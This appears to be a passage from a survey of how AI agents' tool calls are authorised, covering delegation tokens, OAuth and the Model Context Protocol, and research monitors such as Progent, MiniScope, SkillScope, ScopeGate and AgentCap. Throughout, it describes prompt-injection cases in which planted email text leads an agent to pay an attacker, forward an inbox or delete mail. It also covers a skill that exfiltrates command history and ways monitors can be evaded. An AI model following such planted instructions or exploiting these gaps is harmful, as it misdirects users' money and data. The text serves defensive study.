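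Unlike a bank checking a macaroon, the monitor here must decide whether one limit is narrower than another. Niyikiza's draft therefore allows only limits that a program can compare reliably, such as a fixed value, a numerical range or a list. The monitor must refuse any pair of limits for which the draft has no comparison rule. An example in the March revision used a text pattern to allow every file in a folder, but the June revision leaves patterns out of the basic set. Anyone adding them must supply a comparison procedure that always finishes, never accepts a wider limit and gives the same answer in every implementation. The draft gives up some expressiveness to avoid the general problem of ordering scopes.

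Another change between the revisions affects agents that read untrusted text. The March revision had separate tokens for delegating a tool and for calling it. The assistant in the invoice example could have held a payment right that it could pass on but not use, which suited its role. In June, Niyikiza dropped the distinction and only recommended different keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools. The assistant's token would now let it pay the approved suppliers directly, unless the host prevented it.

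Niyikiza also notes that the tokens don't limit how often an agent makes a permitted call. The worker could therefore pay the cleaner £1,500 repeatedly until its token expired. The draft relies on other systems to revoke individual tokens. It also doesn't define how an agent sends a chain of tokens to a service, so two products that follow the draft might still not work together. The comparison rules are new, and Niyikiza reports that their formal verification is still in progress.

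### Scopes decided by an authorisation server

Most commercial services already use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without the user's password. An authorisation server obtains the user's consent where necessary and issues an access token, whose scopes list what the application may do.

OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) is an extension that lets an agent obtain a token with a smaller scope for the next agent. As Niyikiza explains, the agent has to contact the authorisation server, which decides the new scope and enforces the reduction. This puts the decision outside the agents, but they can't delegate this way when the server is unavailable. The new token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but the list is only informational. The last service can't use it to verify that the scope shrank at each step, so it has to trust the server.

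Transaction tokens, a more recent OAuth proposal, address what information reaches the last service. Niyikiza describes them as carrying the identity of the user or agent, the transaction and its authorisation context from one service to the next. He considers them complementary to AATs, which let a holder narrow the rights to particular tools and arguments. A bank that received both could check the limits on a payment and identify the transaction it belonged to.

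The 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to the connection between an agent's software (the client) and a tool server. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different one. A malicious mail server therefore can't use the token it receives from the agent at a payment server that follows the rules.

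The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also prohibits a server from passing on the client's token. If the payment server needs to call the bank, it must use a separate token issued by the bank's authorisation server. This stops a token from spreading through a chain of services, but the bank learns only what the second token records, and the rules don't require that token to identify the assistant or the user's original task.

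The protocol encourages narrow scopes more than it enforces them. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, and the client should ask for no more. If a later request needs another scope, the client should ask for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. An assistant that starts with permission to read files and later needs to write one ends up with both permissions. Its authority grows during the session, which attenuation would not allow. Whether planted text could exploit this depends on how the authorisation server handles the larger request, particularly whether it asks the user again.

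Authorisation is also optional in the protocol. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment (the settings the operating system gives a program when it starts). A server that applies those credentials to whatever the client names exercises ambient authority, as Hardy's compiler did.

| Credential | Who decides the new scope | Whether narrowing is enforced | What the last service learns about the user |
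|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | The holder | Widening fails; narrowing is optional | Whatever the identifier and caveats reveal |
| Biscuit | The holder | Widening fails; narrowing is optional | Whatever facts the token contains |
| AAT | The holder | Widening fails; narrowing is optional, although the depth must rise | The root issuer and each holder's key, but no user identity unless someone adds it |
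| Token exchange | The authorisation server | The server's policy decides | Possibly the user and the earlier agents |
| Model Context Protocol | The authorisation server, after a request from the client | Recommended, but scopes can grow | Whatever the token for that service records |

A holder can pass on a macaroon or a Biscuit token unchanged, and Niyikiza allows a derived AAT to have the same tools, limits and expiry as its parent. These formats prevent a sub-agent from gaining authority, but they don't require an agent to delegate less than it has. If the delegating agent's model chooses the limits, a careless or manipulated choice can give the sub-agent all of that agent's authority. An authorisation server could refuse such a request if it had information about what the subtask needed.

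### When someone copies a token

Suppose the mail tool uses a token that allows reading the inbox until 10:00, and a thief copies it at 9:05. The thief can read the inbox from another computer for the next 55 minutes. The token's narrow scope prevents him from sending mail or making payments, but the mail service accepts his requests to read the inbox as if they came from the assistant.

Agents make such theft easier. Niyikiza points out that their tokens pass through the model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other components can see them. If the host lets the model read the token, planted text could also lead the model to copy it into an email. An audience check like the Model Context Protocol's keeps a thief from using the token at other services, but not at the service it was issued for. Basic macaroons are also bearer credentials, as are Biscuit tokens, according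 to Biscuit's Haskell documentation.

Binding the token to its holder's key addresses this. An AAT contains the holder's public key, and for each call the holder signs a short proof with the private key. The proof includes the token's identifier, the tool, the exact arguments, the time and a single-use number. A thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof. The host has to keep the private key out of the model's context, or planted text could extract it in the same way as the token.

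A thief might also copy the proof. Because the signature covers the arguments, he could repeat only that one call, and only for about a minute with the recommended clock tolerance of 30 seconds either way. Reading the same email again does little harm, but repeating a payment does, so Niyikiza requires the monitor to keep a record of the proofs it has accepted for calls with side effects. The proof can also name the service it is meant for. If it doesn't, another service that accepts the same token might accept the copied proof.

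Other credentials can have this protection too. Madden says OAuth's field for the holder's key can serve as a macaroon caveat. OAuth also has two extensions for this purpose. With one, the client proves that it has the key when it opens a connection, and with the other, called DPoP, it signs a proof for each request. These methods don't help if the thief also steals the private key, or if an agent follows planted instructions, because the agent then signs the attacker's call with its own valid key.

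### What existing systems lack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examine how much of this protection agent software provides. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. They derive eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires more permissions than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent with too broad a scope.

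They looked at three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and at the Model Context Protocol. They ran a real LangGraph workflow in which a script replaced the model and made calls outside the agent's task. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and they read the protocol's specification. They also rated nine existing standards, and some of those ratings appear below.

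| Requirement | The three frameworks | Model Context Protocol | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Each delegation can only narrow | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Token bound to its holder | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partly or no | No | No |
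| Prompt revocation | No | Partly or no | No | Partly |
| Complete, tamper-evident audit | No | No or partly | Partly | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | No | Partly | No | Yes |

The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default. In the LangGraph run, the calls outside the task went through. Using a script was reasonable because the test was of what the framework would allow, not how often a model would misbehave. Dantuluri and Sundi note that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, so developers have to add one.

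The ratings of standards are less certain. Dantuluri and Sundi describe them as their own reading of the specifications, and their two tables rate the protocol differently on key replacement, revocation and audit, so those cells have two answers. The broader finding that none of the nine meets every requirement doesn't depend on those cells. Token exchange can record a chain of delegation, macaroons can narrow the delegated authority, and other standards can bind a token to its holder, but none does everything required.

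They also found no standard that combines narrowing, holder binding, short lifetimes and enforcement outside the model at each delegation. Niyikiza's draft, which isn't among the nine, describes a design that comes close, but it lacks revocation. It is also an individual draft, far from being a standard that services have adopted.

Even a complete specification protects only the services that implement it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote Model Context Protocol servers. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one authentication flaw.

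Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines to show that existing methods can work together. The broker issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks every tool call. It blocked their examples of all four threats, blocked 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average with the broker and all 8,100 actions in the environment without it. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

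Like DelegateGuard's perfect score, most of these results only confirm that the program follows its design. The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that the simulation delegated. The timing shows that checking a token takes almost no time compared with running a model, but it doesn't include turning real tool calls into the broker's simple list of actions. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code or tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the frameworks.

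In one further test, as expected, an attacker could use a stolen token by also presenting the victim's workload identity, the credential that proves which program is making a request. Binding a token to its holder is therefore only as secure as the system that identifies the holder.

Their claim to have blocked the confused deputy also needs qualifying. They define the threat as an authorised agent being used in a way nobody intended, but the broker checks only whether a call falls within the token's limits. If planted text leads the worker to pay the cleaner for work the cleaner never did, the broker would allow the payment, because the token is genuine, its holder is the right one and the amount is within the token's limits.

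## Deciding what permissions a task needs

Narrowing, signatures and revocation don't check whether the root grant is correct. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested several mistakes in that grant, including the extra sink that let two-thirds of the attacks past DelegateGuard. They left the monitor unchanged and replayed their 45 attacks and 45 harmless actions with eleven versions of the root grant and data labels.

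| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grant and labels | 0 | 0 |
| One unnecessary external sink | 30 | 0 |
| One unnecessary external sink, with data labels missing | 30 | 0 |
| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong label on the data | 0 | 45 |
| Permission to transmit missing | 0 | 45 |
| Five other mistakes, such as extra labels or extra delegation depth | 0 | 0 |

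The external sink was a web address that a developer might add for convenience. When the root grant included it, agents could send data there and pass on the right to do so. The monitor still stopped the 15 attacks that relied on a cancelled grant.

An operator would discover any of the three work-blocking mistakes on the first day, but the extra sink blocks nothing, so nobody has a reason to look for it until an attacker uses it.

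DelegateGuard's prototype fills in the root grant from a template for each workflow. For real deployments, Tran-Truong and colleagues propose adding organisational rules and user confirmation, and requiring one or the other before a grant can include a new external sink. Templates suit repeated work, but when a request is one nobody anticipated, a person or a program has to work out what the task needs.

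### Rules written by an operator

The organisation that runs the agent can write the rules in advance. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a monitor called ScopeGate, for which the operator lists the tools an agent may call and the permitted values for sensitive arguments, and sets a ceiling for payments. In one test, a scripted model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate blocked the call because the operator hadn't verified that account. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls, although ten calls are little evidence of how it would handle open-ended work.

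Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model must never write or extend these rules. He calls this circular, because an injection that corrupts the tool call could also corrupt the policy meant to stop it. His ban includes rules that a model drafts offline, before any user makes a request.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that hand-written policies quickly become inadequate, because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts and the definition of sensitive data differs between fields such as healthcare and finance. They also invoke another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, which requires that security not make a system much harder to use. People tend to switch off controls that do. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adds that writing correct policies takes considerable expertise.

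The two sides differ less in practice than in what they argue. Zhang and colleagues' own design learns its data-sharing policy from experience but keeps a separate firewall with fixed rules in case the learned policy is wrong.

### Policies generated from the user's request

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) try to generate rules for each task automatically. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes rules specifying which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. An operator can add fixed rules, which take priority over the generated ones.

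Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, Slack messages, travel and office work while attackers plant text to divert it. GPT-4o acted as both the agent and the policy writer. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. When GPT-4o wrote a policy from the request and never changed it, the rate fell to 2.5% and the agent's utility did not fall much. A simpler defence, in which a model chose a list of tools but set no limits on their arguments, let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work.

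GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some later models resist planted text better even without a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. The AgentDojo results exclude two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues consider these outside Progent's scope because the agent needs permission to book hotels.

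### Whether planted text can corrupt a generated policy

Mellafe Zuvic's circularity argument applies only if the same injection reaches both the tool call and the policy. It doesn't apply if the model writes the policy before the agent opens any emails, because text planted in those emails can't affect the policy. The fall to 2.5% suggests that a request often contains enough information for a useful policy.

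Other systems use the same order. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a ceiling for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, and sub-agents can derive authority only from within that ceiling. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which derives permission for particular operations from the user's words. On its own benchmark, which includes AgentDojo tasks, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. Surapani and colleagues caution that it can be unclear which permissions a request implies, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

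A prompt can contain text the user didn't write. Progent's design assumes the request is harmless, but Zhu and colleagues trust only the user's own instructions. In their example, Alice asks an agent to summarise a customer's message for her team, and the message includes an instruction to delete all her emails. If she pastes the message into her request, the attack reaches the policy writer before any rules exist.

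Attackers can also exploit the list of tools. On Agent Security Bench, a second benchmark, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Their handwritten rules, which used that kind of knowledge, reduced attack success to zero.

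Mellafe Zuvic also considers models tampered with during training. Such a model could write a bad policy without reading any planted text, which gives his wider ban some support that the circularity argument doesn't. Models that haven't been tampered with also make mistakes. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models, asked to infer permissions, left out some that the task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Telling the model to be stricter would make it leave out more of the permissions the task needs.

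### Changing the policy during a task

Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. From the request alone, the policy writer can justify only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy writer proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages.
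3. The agent finds the user's Slack name. The policy writer proposes allowing posts only to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the policy writer falls for it, it proposes adding the tool that sends email.

Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If no such call exists, as at step 3, Progent applies the change automatically. The changes at steps 2 and 4 would widen the policy, so they need approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of proposed updates needed approval.

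The solver can't distinguish a legitimate widening of permissions from a malicious one. At both step 2 and step 4, the reason for granting more authority comes from an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but whoever approves the change still has to recognise the attack.

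Shi and colleagues tried several ways of approving policy changes. When the system accepted every proposal, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, fewer than with the fixed policy. Since no proposal was rejected, that result depended on GPT-4o rarely proposing what the attacker wanted. Attacks written to make GPT-4o widen the policy raised the rate only slightly. Refusing every widening was a little safer, but the agent could then never finish the to-do list. Manual review brought the rate to zero, though Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted transfers and would reject any malicious address.

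Attackers can also exploit automatic narrowing. After step 2, the policy allows Slack messages to anyone. If planted text led the policy writer to restrict messages to the attacker's name at step 3, the solver would find that the change added no permissions, and Progent would apply it. The check protects only against additions to a policy, so an attacker can still use any value the policy already allows.

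### The smallest set of scopes for a plan

MiniScope calculates permissions instead of asking a model to judge them. It starts from a service's public documentation, which lists the OAuth scopes that permit each operation. If one scope permits everything another does and more, MiniScope treats it as broader. The agent submits a plan of the operations it intends to call, and MiniScope solves an optimisation problem:

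minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one selected scope permits each planned operation

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant too much when several scopes permit the same operation, as is the case for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. Suppose a plan needs operations A and B. One scope permits A and two other operations, a second permits B and two different ones, and a third permits A, B and two more. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation gives the agent six operations in total, whereas the third scope alone gives it four.

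If the agent doesn't have all the selected scopes, MiniScope prompts the user to grant the missing ones. It then checks each call and adds the user's real credentials only to calls that the granted scopes permit, so the agent never holds those credentials.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared MiniScope with language models asked to choose the smallest set of permissions themselves. Commercial models scored 70–83% for optimality and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added about 1–6% to the agent's running time. It also found six real connectors (ready-made links between an assistant and a service) with more permissions than they needed.

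MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user's task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases. If a plan included such a tool, MiniScope would calculate the smallest permission for that tool, which would still be more than the task needs.

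Which permission set counts as smallest also depends on the formula used to measure size. Counting operations gives deleting a message the same weight as reading one, although Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that there may be more than one minimal set, and that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this. Two sets might each be enough for the task without either containing the other, so choosing between them would require a criterion other than least privilege.

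### Showing a tool only when the task needs it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method that controls tool exposure by choosing at every step which tools an agent can see and name. A developer first describes what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. For riskier tools, the developer also lists facts that a trusted source must confirm, such as the recipient of an email.

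Software then looks for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and shows the agent the next tool it needs. A tool that can change or send anything stays hidden until the required facts have been confirmed. If several sequences would work, the software chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A read-only tool has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. With the default λ of 2, one tool with a risk of 4 adds as much to the score as eight extra steps. The software therefore chooses a read-only sequence over one that includes such a tool if the read-only sequence is less than eight steps longer.

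Iyer and Babu tested the method with seven models on their own benchmark. They report that it eliminated unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools and injected calls to them, while agents still completed tasks that required authorised actions. The host must reject calls to hidden tools, or an agent could call one by guessing its name. The confirmed facts must also come from a user's action, verified metadata or a system check, because the defence failed when they let planted text set those facts.

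The method does not limit a tool's arguments once the tool is visible. In one example, the tool for sending email appears after the agent reads an email, because reading it confirms the recipient from verified metadata. The agent can therefore send email just after reading a message that may contain planted instructions.

The four methods would treat the invoice task differently. Suppose the user asked the assistant to pay approved suppliers, and the planted email contains a request to send £1,800 to the outsider's account.

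| Method | What limits the payment | What happens to the planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rules | A list of verified accounts | The monitor refuses it, but also refuses a new supplier until someone updates the list |
| Progent | Rules from the request, updated during the task | It fails if the rules already name the suppliers' accounts; if they leave the payee open, it can go through |
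| MiniScope | A scope that permits payments | It goes through once the user has granted that scope |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | The payment tool stays hidden until a trusted source confirms the required facts | It can go through once the tool is visible |

Only the operator's rules and a sufficiently specific Progent policy distinguish the outsider's account from a supplier's. If the user had asked only for a summary, MiniScope and Risk-Aware Causal Gating would be more useful, because the assistant would have no permission to pay anyone, or no payment tool.

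### Extra actions inside packaged skills

A user can also extend what an agent does by installing a skill, which combines instructions with optional code. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, describe a skill called "deep-work". Its stated purpose is to record periods of focused work and chart them, but it also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with the user's command history and details that identify the computer.

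Wu and colleagues call a sensitive action over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task can succeed without it. Sending a report is therefore acceptable if the user asked to share it, but over-privileged if the user asked only to see it.

SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, and picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It generates tasks that the skill could perform and runs each one with and without the suspect action. If the run without the action still meets the user's goal, SkillScope marks the action as unnecessary. It then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only under conditions tied to the task, instead of deleting the action for everyone.

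SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.53% on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Wu and colleagues then examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, nearly one in ten. Some of these may come from careless developers rather than attackers, since the test doesn't depend on intent.

Rewriting the skills reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in that test. A monitor would have to stop the remaining 11% or so.

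### Asking the user

Progent and MiniScope both leave difficult decisions to a person. Zhu and colleagues describe how products did the same in late 2025. Claude asked about every call to a tool server the user had added. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran low-risk actions automatically and asked about riskier ones, such as network access. ChatGPT and Claude asked for a fixed set of permissions when a user first connected a service such as Gmail, and made later calls without asking. People who built their own agents had to set permissions themselves, and often gave the agents full access for convenience.

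Frequent permission requests interrupt people and can tire them into approving without reading. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Users who approve that often get little practice at refusing, but the rate doesn't show that they were careless, because careful users would also approve most requests if most were legitimate. To measure scrutiny, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many harmful ones users refused.

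Asking users less often should help. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Because the users were simulated, the result doesn't show how well real people would answer. MiniScope also has an "always allow" option that applies to all future sessions. If a tired user chooses it for a broad scope, MiniScope won't ask again when planted text later prompts the agent to use that scope.

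The wording of a permission request affects what the user can detect. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope asks for full access to Gmail in order to send and delete messages. The user refuses, which blocks both the deletion and the reply. A user who badly wanted the reply might have approved both.

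If the agent in the invoice task asks to add a named account that isn't in the supplier register, the user can see exactly what has changed. The user couldn't see this from a request to "allow payments", because the task includes payments anyway. Tran-Truong and colleagues' rule of confirming each new external sink leads to specific questions like the first, and it covers the one mistake in their test that let attacks through.

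## Checking each tool call before it runs

A register of approved suppliers stops the planted payment only if some component checks the payment against it before the payment is made. In many agents, no component does this. The host confirms that the model is allowed to use the tool it named, then runs that tool with whatever values the model supplied.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Mellafe Zuvic separates two decisions that developers often treat as one. Tool exposure, which he calls capability gating, determines which tools an agent can see and name. Per-call authorisation happens each time the model emits a call and determines whether this principal may make this call now, with these argument values.

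The finance sub-agent needs the payment tool to do its job, so the developer has to expose it. Paying £2,500 to the paper merchant and paying £1,800 to the outsider are both calls to that tool, and both fit its schema, which states what type of value each argument takes. A schema check would reject the word "lots" as an amount, but it doesn't verify whether the company owes the money.

If the host makes no further check, the model's output determines who gets paid. The host then becomes a confused deputy, because it has the authority to pay and uses it for any well-formed account number. Exposing a tool in this way authorizes every later call in advance, which violates Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation.

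### What three frameworks did by default

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read their public source code and recorded the exact versions so that others could repeat the work. He looked for a check that examines the argument values after the model emits a call and before the tool takes effect. The check had to be deterministic, meaning that it involves no model and always gives the same answer to the same input. It also had to fail closed, so that the software refuses the call if the check can't run.

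LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit all controlled which tools an agent could use, but none had such a check by default. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the input, and runs it. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it the model's values. If it doesn't exist, the model gets a "not found" result and nobody gets a security alert. The Stripe toolkit lets developers choose the permitted actions and restrict the API key, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and redirect address.

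Mellafe Zuvic also ran LangChain's normal code against a mock payment service, using the scripted call that ScopeGate later blocked. Without ScopeGate, the call replaced the merchant's payout account with the attacker's.

One independent researcher did the audit, and he tested no live service. Stripe's servers may run checks that don't appear in the public toolkit. He doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the three products, since their designs leave this check to the developers who build agents with them.

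*Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, CrewAI and LangChain where those developers can run a policy check while the tool call waits. It treats LangChain's callback as a point where a developer can block calls, but Mellafe Zuvic says in the audit that the callback only observes them, because its return value doesn't block the call. On either account, someone has to install the check, so the finding about defaults still holds.

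### What changed by the end of 2026

In LangChain's November 2026 documentation, human approval is still something the developer adds. The developer lists the tools that need approval, and calls to any other tool run without a pause. Newer versions also let the developer make the pause depend on the call's arguments, for example by pausing only when the payee isn't in the supplier register.

LangChain evaluates that condition again after the reviewer answers, and if it no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, if a payment pauses because the account is unlisted, and a colleague adds the account to the register before the reviewer rejects the payment, the payment still goes through. LangChain tells developers that the condition must give the same result both times. Its next major release is due to change the default for whether several calls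 pause together or separately, but this won't affect whether they pause.

Stripe puts more of the checking in its own service, where the agent's software can't skip it. According to Stripe's developer documentation page *API keys*, a business can tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and approval rules then apply to that key automatically. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists the actions that need a reviewer by default: refunds, cancelled subscriptions, outbound payments and transfers, payouts, and currency conversions. An administrator can delete a rule, make it depend on the amount or the request rate, or set it to block the action outright.

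Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server on which one tool handles nearly every kind of change, from creating a refund to editing a customer's details. The tool's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a call needs approval, so Stripe decides whether to require confirmation based on the action inside the call. From December 2026, the server accepts only agent-tagged keys and OAuth, not the older, unrestricted keys.

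These rules check each call without the business having to write any code, but they rely on a person to spot the wrong account. They don't cover an agent that uses an ordinary untagged key outside Stripe's tool server. Elsewhere, such checks are still only recommended. For authorised security testing, OpenAI tells developers to compare each call's target, arguments and caller with the approved scope, and to put validation beside the tool that causes the effect. The evidence on LlamaIndex still comes from the audit of version 0.14.23.

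### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

A missing check does harm only when a model emits a bad call. Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models did this in a sandbox that blocked all real effects. He counted an attack as successful if the model attempted the unauthorised action, so his figures don't measure how often breaches occur.

Twelve cheaper models, of the kind that suits high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it in every trial and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none, but some flagships also had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic infers from price which models companies are likely to deploy, and has no data on which ones they actually use.

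An attacker's wording also affects how often a model attempts the harmful action. Separate tests compared a crude instruction with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. The second version raised GLM-4.7's attempt rate from 28.3% to 100% and Mistral Large's from 2.7% to 45.9%. A model that resists a benchmark's crude attacks may therefore do much worse against a plausible business email. All these trials used one author's attack texts, one delivery method and a single exchange with the model, so the rates may not carry over to other settings.

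### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, makes the missing check in five stages. Suppose the operator's policy for the finance sub-agent lists the payment tool, the accounts of the three approved suppliers and a ceiling of £3,000 per payment. ScopeGate would apply it in this order:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. If the sub-agent calls a tool that changes payout accounts, ScopeGate refuses because the operator never listed it.
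2. **Authorisation.** Every restricted argument must have a permitted value. The planted payment fails here because the outsider's account isn't on the list.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling. If the model misreads the merchant's £2,500 as £25,000, the payment fails at this stage.
4. **Idempotency.** The call must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The key has to come from trusted software, not the model.
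5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every stage, and treats any error in its own code as a refusal.

Repeated requests can come from ordinary faults as well as attacks. LangChain warns that if a reviewer answers several approvals together and one answer is invalid, the other tools can run while their approvals still appear to be pending. If the reviewer answers those approvals again, the tools run twice. ScopeGate's fourth stage checks only that a key is present, so the payment service still has to detect the repeated request.

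The published algorithm has other gaps the operator would need to fill. It checks only the arguments for which the operator wrote a list, whereas Niyikiza's draft disallows any argument that a restricted token doesn't mention. The ceiling limits each payment but not the total, like a macaroon's caveat on the amount.

Mellafe Zuvic's tests also found a flaw in an early version, which caught excessive amounts by checking whether they were greater than a ceiling. Computer arithmetic has a special value, not-a-number, for results such as zero divided by zero, and it never counts as greater than another number. A call with not-a-number as its amount therefore passed. The current version requires the amount to be finite and within the range, so it rejects not-a-number. This fix follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

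After that repair, ScopeGate blocked all 48 malformed or disguised calls in the test suite, including calls with invisible characters or lookalike letters in account names, values of the wrong type, altered tool names or missing keys. Like DelegateGuard's perfect score, this result confirms that the program follows its rules, and the not-a-number case shows why such tests are still worth running.

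### AgentCap's two checks

ScopeGate needs a list of permitted payees in advance. That works when payees come from a supplier register, but not when the user names a new one in the request. AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao described in November 2026, can also take account of where the payee's name came from.

Its agents reach their tools through a wrapper that sends each proposed call to a policy engine. If the engine approves, it issues a signed capability for that request, and a separate gateway verifies the capability before forwarding the call. The engine issues it only if all seven of these conditions hold:

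1. The agent isn't in the sandbox, where AgentCap puts agents after repeated anomalies.
2. The policy's catalogue contains the requested capability.
3. Any protected argument, such as the payee, comes from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the purpose that the agent has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds every capability that this one depends on, in the same session. In the published banking policy, an agent must hold the capability to read the balance before it can send money.
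7. The new capability wouldn't form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send messages outside.

As in DelegateGuard, the agent declares its own purpose, so the fourth condition does little to stop a manipulated model. In the invoice task, the third condition provides most of the protection.

The trust score is meant to restrict an agent that keeps probing the policy. It starts at 0.8. A normal outcome raises it by 1% of the remaining distance to 1, and an anomaly, such as a refused call, reduces it by 30%. Three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second and enters the sandbox after the third.

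The published banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. With the default settings, one refused payment would prevent the agent from obtaining another payment capability until 79 normal outcomes had restored its score. An outsider whose planted payment is refused could therefore still delay payment of the cleaner's invoice. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings and report that none blocked a legitimate request, but each trial included only one such request.

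The gateway makes the second check immediately before the tool runs. It verifies the capability's signature and confirms that the capability hasn't expired, been revoked or used up its budget. It also confirms that the right agent is presenting the capability and that the call matches the action and resource named in it. In the banking policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, so a leaked one soon becomes useless.

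Unlike the signed proof in Niyikiza's draft, AgentCap's capability doesn't contain the argument values, so the gateway can use it to confirm that the agent may send money, but not that the payee is the one the engine approved. AgentCap relies on the wrapper to forward the same call it submitted for approval, and assumes that attackers can't bypass the wrapper.

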